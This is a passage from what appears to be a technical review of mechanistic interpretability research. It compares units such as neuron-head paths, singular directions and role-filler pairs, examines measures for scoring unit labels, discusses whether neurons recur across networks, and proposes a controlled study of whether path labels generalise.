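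In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split single heads and MLP layers into smaller parts without training new directions. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way to write any matrix as a sum of one-dimensional pieces. The directions the pieces read from are perpendicular to one another, as are the directions they write to. In GPT-2 small, the matrix that determines what a head writes has 65 such pieces once biases are included.

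The team trained only a mask, which sets how much of each piece to keep. The pieces they dropped received the signal from an altered sentence instead.

| Task | Directions dropped | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy with mask | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Gender of pronouns | 97% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Choosing a greater number | 95% | not reported | not reported | 0.33 |

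In one name-mover head from the indirect-object circuit, one direction responded positively to names and negatively to action words such as "went". Another responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention, and a third responded almost only to the first token of the text. These descriptions are based on how strongly example words activate each direction. For pronouns, the team also tested an intervention, and reversed the model's choice between "he" and "she" by changing the strength of a direction. They say the causal role of each direction remains unclear.

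The decomposition's directions are at right angles for mathematical convenience, but a network's concepts may not be. If a head passes on two signals with equal strength, the decomposition also isn't unique, because any rotation of the two directions within their plane is equally valid.

An exact sum can need far fewer units if they are singular directions rather than neuron-head pairs. In CLIP-ResNet, each head writes within 64 dimensions, so the same decomposition would give at most 64 directions per head. The 48 heads of RN50x16 would therefore have at most 3,072 directions, compared with 147,456 neuron-head pairs. With the attention weights fixed, the two sets would rebuild the image vector equally well. Bu and Gandelsman do not compare them, so it is unknown which would be easier to label.

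### Units that multiply

All of these methods add up contributions, but some steps in a network multiply two signals. Each neuron in Llama, for example, multiplies a sum of its inputs by a second sum that acts as a gate. If the sum is 3 and the gate is 2, the neuron outputs 6, ignoring the gate's nonlinearity. Multiplying each signal by its gradient assigns 6 to the routes into the sum and another 6 to the routes into the gate, for a total of 12. Arora and colleagues halve both so that the total is 6. This is a reasonable convention, but the output does not consist of two separate parts.

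Attention scores have the same structure. Braun and colleagues write each score as a sum over pairs of pieces, one for the attending position and one for the position it attends to. In one pair they found, the piece for the attending position is active on forms of "to be", and the other is active on words such as "there" and "it". A pair's term is large only when both pieces are active, so the natural unit is the pair.

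McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found signs of multiplication in how networks represent the order of words. Simply adding word vectors would make "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" identical. A tensor product representation instead multiplies each word, called a filler, by a vector for its position, called a role, and then adds up the pairs. Take cats = (2, 1), dogs = (1, 3), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), and leave out the verb:

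| Sentence | Sum of words | Sum of role-filler products |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (3, 4) | (2, 1, 1, 3) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 4) | (1, 3, 2, 1) |

In this example, the products put the subject in the first two numbers and the object in the last two. Other role vectors would spread both over all four numbers, but the sentences would still differ.

The team fitted such formulas to the internal vectors of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They then replaced the model's vectors for the input with those from the formula. When the roles matched the task's structure, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task. The team also edited single pairs, for example by moving "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded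 about 90% of the time as if its input had changed accordingly.

To test whether the formula had merely memorised a separate vector for each combination of word and position, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when fitting it. For small networks trained on lists of letters, for example, they might leave out every list with C in third place. In almost all of these networks, the formula still represented the missing combinations far better than chance, which suggests that the networks build the combinations systematically from their parts.

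McCoy and colleagues choose the possible roles in advance and do not claim that a network computes these products. But if one route supplies "cats" and another supplies "subject", their product can't be attributed to either route alone. A sum over paths can still be exact if one factor is treated as a fixed weight, as attention weights are, but the path's label must then include what determines that weight. Once a network has formed a pair, this problem disappears, because the pairs add up and a later path can carry one as a single signal.

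### How the units compare

| Unit | Agreement with the model | Number of units | Evidence for labels | Extra training | What determines the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-head pairs | Exact sum, with attention weights fixed | 29,491 for a loss of about 5% in accuracy | Pairs for two words tracked properties of cars | None | The network's neurons and heads |
| MLP neurons | Nearly perfect on verb agreement | About 200 | Interventions matched five of six groups | None | The nonlinearity |
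| Transcoder features | Same next token on half of the prompts | Often hundreds per prompt after pruning | Interventions broadly agreed | A transcoder | Training and number of features |
| Pieces of the weights | Loss of 2.84 to 3.02, compared with 2.71 | 205 per position, about 10,000 in total | Inputs about as coherent as for transcoders | The pieces | Training objectives |
| Singular directions | Exact match of 0.33 to 0.86 | 3% to 9% of directions | Example words and pronoun edits | Only a mask | Right angles between directions |
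| Role-filler pairs | Within 2.4 points on six tasks | One per word so far, at each position | About 90% of edits worked | A fitted formula | Roles chosen by researchers |

The rows cannot be ranked because they describe different models, tasks and measures. Even studies that share a model and a task may not have comparable scores. The original indirect-object circuit and the singular directions both come from GPT-2 small, but the circuit study measured the average preference for the right name, while the singular-direction study measured how closely the masked model matched the original model. Bu and Gandelsman compared pairs with neurons, Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features, and Braun and colleagues compared pieces of the weights with transcoders. None of the work cited here compares single paths with learned features, pieces of the weights, singular directions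 or role-filler pairs on the same model.

Two of the usual arguments for paths also apply to some of the other units. Neurons and singular directions, like paths, need no extra training. Their contributions also sum exactly after the last nonlinearity, as those of paths do, and the pieces of the weights add up to the original matrices when the remainder is included. These are advantages over transcoders, whose errors leave part of the model unexplained, but they are not reasons to prefer paths to whole neurons.

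Only a path shows the order of the steps from input to output. In the Dallas example, that order predicted what would happen when the team suppressed the "Texas" neurons, which a list of 23 labelled neurons could not have done.

A network has a large number of paths, and the nodes along them may themselves mix several concepts. Tracing paths only among a small set of labelled neurons or features reduces both problems, but it can miss some of the strongest paths, as it did in Liu and colleagues' digit classifier.

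## Testing path labels and repeating the result across networks

Knowing the order of the steps along a path explains little if the steps are mislabeled. Researchers test a label by using it to predict how active the unit will be on new inputs, then scoring the prediction. Labels have to pass this test in more than one network before anyone can call paths in general interpretable.

### Scoring a label

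Oikarinen and colleagues fitted the label tests from 19 earlier studies into one scheme, which compares two lists of numbers. One list gives the unit's activity on each input, and the other shows how well each input fits the label. The second list can come from human raters, an annotated dataset, a model's judgement, or the prompts given to an image generator. The studies used many different formulas to turn the two lists into a score, often without a stated reason.

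A path fits this scheme if one number describes its activity. For a neuron-head pair in CLIP-ResNet, that number is the neuron's activation summed over image locations, weighted by the head's attention. Its sign matters because CLIP-ResNet's positional embeddings can make it negative. Bu and Gandelsman ranked images by the absolute size of a pair's contribution, so their galleries could mix strongly positive and strongly negative cases. In Complete Path Contribution, the number is the path's contribution to one output score, relative to a stated baseline.

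In a made-up example, 100 out of 10,000 images show butterflies. Of those, 20 show butterflies on clothing, including 10 on T-shirts. A path is active on exactly the 20 images of butterflies on clothing.

| Label | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly T-shirt | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.5 |
| Butterfly clothing | 20 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
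| Butterfly | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 99.2% | 0.2 |

Recall is the share of images activating the path that fit the label, and precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the path. A gallery of top images measures only recall, so it cannot distinguish "butterfly clothing" from the broader label "butterfly". Precision alone cannot distinguish "butterfly clothing" from the narrower label "butterfly T-shirt". Accuracy barely separates the three labels, because nearly all the images neither fit the label nor activate the path. This is a particular problem for paths, which are supposed to pick out narrow sub-concepts and so would be active on few images.

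### Which measures fail

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 measures of how well a label fits by spoiling good labels. In one test, they randomly unmarked half of the inputs marked as fitting a label. In the other, they randomly marked extra inputs, roughly doubling the number marked. A useful measure should give the spoiled label a lower score. The table shows how often each measure did so, averaged over several vision and language models.

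| Measure | Score fell when the label was too narrow | Score fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Correlation, on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 (combines recall and precision) | 94% | 100% |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% |

The only measures that passed were the last three in the table, cosine similarity, and AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall. Correlation on "top and random" inputs failed, which matters because studies of language models often use it to save work. Half of its test inputs activate the unit strongly, so too few of them can reveal that a label is too broad.

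The team also tested the measures on units whose correct labels they knew, such as the neurons in a classifier's final layer. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall.

A measure must at least pass these checks. The scheme covers only what activates a unit, so it takes a separate test to find what a path adds to the output, such as removing the path and seeing whether the output changes as the label predicts.

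Labels are harder to test for paths than for single neurons, because all 48 pairs from one neuron in CLIP-ResNet share the same activation map, and a label can predict a pair's activity just by describing the neuron. For example, if "butterfly clothing" correlated at 0.60 with the pair of neuron 624 and head 21, and at 0.58 with that neuron's other pairs, the label would be a fair description of the neuron but have almost nothing to do with head 21. To support the claim about paths, a label has to predict its own pair clearly better than it predicts the neuron's other pairs.

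### Checking for several meanings

A label can also score badly because the unit has several meanings and the label names only one. The Polysemanticity Index of Gupta and Kumar measures whether the image patches that activate a unit most fall into distinct groups. They computed it for the channels of a ResNet-50 as follows:

1. Collect the 50 patches with the highest activations and turn them into CLIP vectors.
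2. Sort the vectors into two to five groups, and measure how well separated the groups are.
3. Measure how closely the groups match the dataset's class labels.
4. Compare each group with a list of descriptions, and measure how far the best description is ahead of the second best.
5. Compare the three scores with what chance would give, rescale them so that chance is 0.5, and multiply them.

A unit at chance on all three scores gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Gupta and Kumar describe getting the chance level for the separation of groups by rotating all the vectors together, which preserves the distances between them and so should not change the separation. Yet they report that this score alone perfectly distinguishes the last layer's channels from chance, which should be impossible with the procedure they describe.

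The rankings are also unstable. When 40 patches were used instead of 50, the new channel ranking correlated at only about 0.42 with the original. Description scores from another text encoder correlated at 0.21 with the first set. The index may help find candidates for closer study, but it is too unreliable to certify an individual unit.

Gupta and Kumar tested ten high-scoring neurons by pasting new patches over the most activating part of an image. A patch from the same group as the part it covered raised the activation slightly, while a patch from the neuron's other group lowered it. The second result is puzzling because a neuron with two meanings should respond strongly to both kinds of patch.

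To apply the index to a neuron-head pair, one would choose patches by the product of the neuron's activation and the head's attention weight at each location. If splitting a neuron by head separates its meanings, its pairs should score lower than the neuron. But a low score would not prove that a pair has a single meaning. The index multiplies three scores, so a pair with two clear groups can still score low if neither group matches a description well. A patch swap can also change where the head attends, so the test would need to record the activation and attention weight separately.

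### Three ways for a result to recur

The CLIP-ResNet result could recur in another network in three senses:

- **The method runs.** A researcher can list the paths, and their contributions add up to the output. The algebra guarantees this wherever the last step has the right form, even in an untrained network.
- **The paths can be labelled.** People can describe a good share of the paths, and the descriptions predict what happens on new inputs.
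- **The same paths reappear.** A path in one network has a counterpart in another that responds to the same inputs and has the same effect.

Bu and Gandelsman's claim requires paths that people can label, but the same paths don't have to appear in every network. But most of the evidence on recurrence is about whether the same parts, usually neurons, reappear across networks.

### Neurons that reappear

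*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., 2023) looked for shared neurons in eight image models, including a small CLIP-ResNet, two other ResNets and several image generators. The team ran the models on the same images and measured how strongly the neurons' activation maps correlated. They kept a pair of neurons from two models only if each was among the other's five closest matches. After they merged near-duplicates, about 50 shared concepts typically remained, such as hands, contours and the colour red. The team named the concepts by looking at examples, so the study did not test labels on new inputs.

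In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, which should make matching neurons easier to find. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted a chance baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium and about 4% of those in GPT-2 small exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. These neurons usually had clear interpretations, such as responding to medical text or to a comma just before the current word.

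The share of universal neurons depends on the cutoff, and Gurnee and colleagues say no cutoff is principled. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found shares of 11.3%, 5.7% and 2.4% for GPT-2 small with cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. They also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little. The others make up about 94% of the neurons, so this result is surprising and needs an independent check.

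Some recurring roles involve both a neuron and an attention head. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that control how much a head attends to the first token, which in effect turns the head on or off. A sum over paths leaves out influences on attention, so it could miss one of the clearest neuron-head relationships known to recur.

Larger models share more neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of all their neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared different families of language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60%. Untrained networks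 produced very few matches, and their number did not rise steadily with size.

The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew. In one family of image models, the share of neurons that GPT-5.4 classified as responding to a single visual feature rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. Dravid and colleagues suggest that networks represent the most useful features with nearly one neuron each and mix the rest in ways that differ between networks.

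Their study includes a strict test of one label, for a matched neuron in the language model Pythia-6.9B that seemed to respond to JavaScript. The team ranked the functions in a separate collection of code by this neuron's activity and kept the highest-ranked ones, up to the amount of JavaScript in the collection. The selection had an F1 score of 0.98 against the true JavaScript functions. An unmatched neuron that also activates on JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. The team chose this neuron as a case study, so the score doesn't show how well a typical matched neuron would do.

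These results are only indirect evidence about paths. The neurons that recur across networks tend to be the clean ones, which need splitting least. Splitting by path would be most useful for mixed neurons, which seem least likely to have counterparts in other networks. Dravid and colleagues caution that matched neurons do not account for all the computation that networks share, since some of it may involve circuits, heads or directions across many neurons.

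### Heads, and what it would take to match a path

A neuron-head pair can reappear exactly in another network only if both the neuron and the head do. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 variants of small GPT-like models, most of them 50 times, with different random starting weights each time. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another copy of the same variant that had the most similar attention on the same prompts.

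In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Since attention weights are never negative, even unrelated heads have some similarity, so 0.70 doesn't mean that heads are 70% the same. Longer prompts lowered the similarity, while training with weight decay, which discourages large weights, raised it. The comparison covered only where heads attend, but a path also depends on what they write.

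Suppose 5% of the neurons and half of the heads in one network had counterparts in another, independently of each other. Then at most 2.5% of the neuron-head pairs could have exact counterparts. A pair might still correspond to a group of pairs if two heads in the other network together do what one head does in the first.

One could also match pairs directly by correlating their activity between two networks. But if neuron A in one CLIP-ResNet matches neuron B in another, nearly all of A's pairs will correlate with nearly all of B's, because the pairs in each set share one activation map. A correlation is therefore evidence of matching paths only if a particular combination of heads stands out from the rest. The closest thing to such evidence is the match in path activity between Liu and colleagues' two retina networks.

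### The same descriptions in 151 small transformers

The most thorough repetition of a path analysis used very simple networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers from different random starting weights to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no neurons. The team split the computation into the attention calculation, the path through the head and the direct path. They studied one network closely and described the parts like this:

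- The head attends more to larger numbers, whatever the last number in the sequence is.
- The path through the head copies the numbers that the head attends to.
- The direct path hardly matters.

They then measured these properties in all 151 networks. On average, increasing a number by 1 multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4. For the sequence 10, 12, 13, 9, this puts about 76% of the attention on 13 and 22% on 12. The path through the head raised the score of the number it copied above the other scores by about 22 on average, while the direct path's entries averaged only about 2.5 in size. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy, and removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on word order barely changed this.

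Most of these measurements varied little between networks. This is good evidence that a description from one network can hold in others of the same design, and that the same path can reappear with the same role.

Gross and colleagues also used the descriptions to prove minimum accuracies. Checking all 16.8 million possible sequences gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A proof based mainly on the split into three parts guaranteed at least 95% accuracy with about 4 million times less computation. Proofs that relied on more of the descriptions needed even less computation, but they guaranteed only about 70% or less.

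The guarantee falls because the descriptions leave out small irregularities in the weights. These do little harm in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. The descriptions are therefore accurate summaries, but they leave part of the computation unexplained. This test is stricter than predicting activity on a sample of inputs because it covers every possible input.

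The setting is also about as favourable as possible. The task has an obvious solution, and the network has a single head and no neurons, so there were no polysemantic neurons to split. The team checked their proof method on another 604 networks with different sequence lengths, but these had the same design and the same kind of task.

### A study that could settle the claim

Settling the claim would take a study that tests labels in many kinds of network and treats paths the same way as other units. It could run as follows:

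1. List the networks in advance, covering several architectures and training objectives. The list might include CLIP-ResNet, CLIP-ViT, an ImageNet classifier, an image model trained without labels and a language model, with several random starts for each.
2. Fix what counts as a path in each network before looking at any results.
3. Draw 200 paths at random from each network, along with equal numbers of neurons, heads and learned features.
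4. Have people or a model write a label for each unit from one set of inputs, without knowing what kind of unit it is.
5. Have someone else use each label to predict the unit's activity on a separate set of inputs, and score the predictions with correlation and F1.
6. Repeat the procedure on untrained networks and on mismatched neuron-head pairs.

Since 80% of the pairs in RN50x16 add little to its accuracy, about 160 of the 200 pairs drawn at random in step 3 would barely affect the output. A second sample, weighted towards pairs with larger contributions, would show whether the important paths can be labelled. The study should report both samples, since a clear label is of little use if the path has almost no effect.

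Equal numbers are not always possible. RN50x16 has only 48 heads, so the study would use all of them and accept a larger margin of error. The study also needs a single number for each unit's activity. Heads and whole neurons write in several directions, so the study would measure each one's contribution along the direction that captures most of its variation.

The test inputs must include enough examples of rare concepts. The 1,000 ImageNet images in the CLIP-ResNet study would be too few to test a label such as "monarch butterfly". Researchers can add more inputs that activate a unit strongly, but they must then give each of those inputs less weight in the score. Otherwise, the test has the same flaw as testing on top and random inputs.

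Untrained networks are a necessary control because a random network can still respond to brightness, colour or edges, and someone could write a plausible label for that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same method on networks with random weights and counting how many of them score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value, which measures how surprising the trained network's score would be if its training made no difference, is

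p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 19 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/20, or 0.05. A single untrained network is therefore not enough.

For the mismatched pairs, one would take the label for a neuron and one head and test it on the same neuron with a different head. In CLIP-ResNet, this would show whether the label depends on the path or only on the neuron. One could also test the label on a different neuron with the same head, to see whether it only describes where the head attends.

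Strict controls can eliminate most of the results that at first look positive. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about structure in large models trained on biological data. About 40 looked at least somewhat positive. Roughly 27 of those passed their main control, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest one.

### How many paths and how many networks

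The study needs a rule for when a label counts as correct. One option is to require that the label predict its own unit better than 95% of the labels written for other units do. About 5% of meaningless labels would then pass by chance.

Suppose that 60% of 200 random paths pass in one network. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07

The true share of paths with correct labels in that network is then probably between 53% and 67%. This is precise enough to show that many paths can be labelled, but not always to show that paths do better than other units. If 60% of 200 paths and 50% of 200 neurons had correct labels, the difference would be 10 points, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points. With 800 of each, the margin would fall to about 5 points.

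Testing more paths from the same network doesn't show whether the result holds in other networks, so the sample size for that claim is the number of networks tested. Suppose a network passes if its paths outperform the controls and the other units, and that five out of five randomly sampled networks pass. If only 55% of all networks would pass, the chance of this result would be 0.55⁵, or about 5%. At the 5% significance level, five successes therefore rule out only pass rates below about 55%.

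| Networks tested, all of which pass | Lower bound on the pass rate (one-sided, 95%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 151 | 98% |

The last row would apply to Gross and colleagues' transformers if all 151 counted as passes. The 98% would then describe networks of the same design, trained on the same task from new random starts. It would not extend to CLIP or a large language model, because the sample included neither.

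For the same reason, five training runs of CLIP-ResNet count as one example of an architecture and training objective, not as five randomly sampled networks. They show how much the result varies with the starting weights. Nobody can sample at random from all possible neural networks, so a realistic study would sample from a list, such as widely used public models, and limit its conclusion to that list.

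### Results that would count against the claim

Researchers should decide what would count as failure before they run the study. Several results would be hard to reconcile with the claim that examining paths uncovers interpretable units:

- Labels for paths in trained networks pass no more often than labels for paths in untrained ones.
- A label predicts a neuron's other paths as well as it predicts its own path, so that the head adds nothing.
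- Random paths pass much less often than the same number of random neurons or learned features.
- Labels predict when a path is active, but removing the path does not have the effect that they imply.
- Paths pass in CLIP-ResNet and fail in most other architectures or training objectives.

These failures would weaken the claim to different degrees. If paths could be labelled but neurons did better, paths would still be interpretable, but there would be less reason to use them. If paths passed only in CLIP-ResNet, the original finding would still hold for that model.
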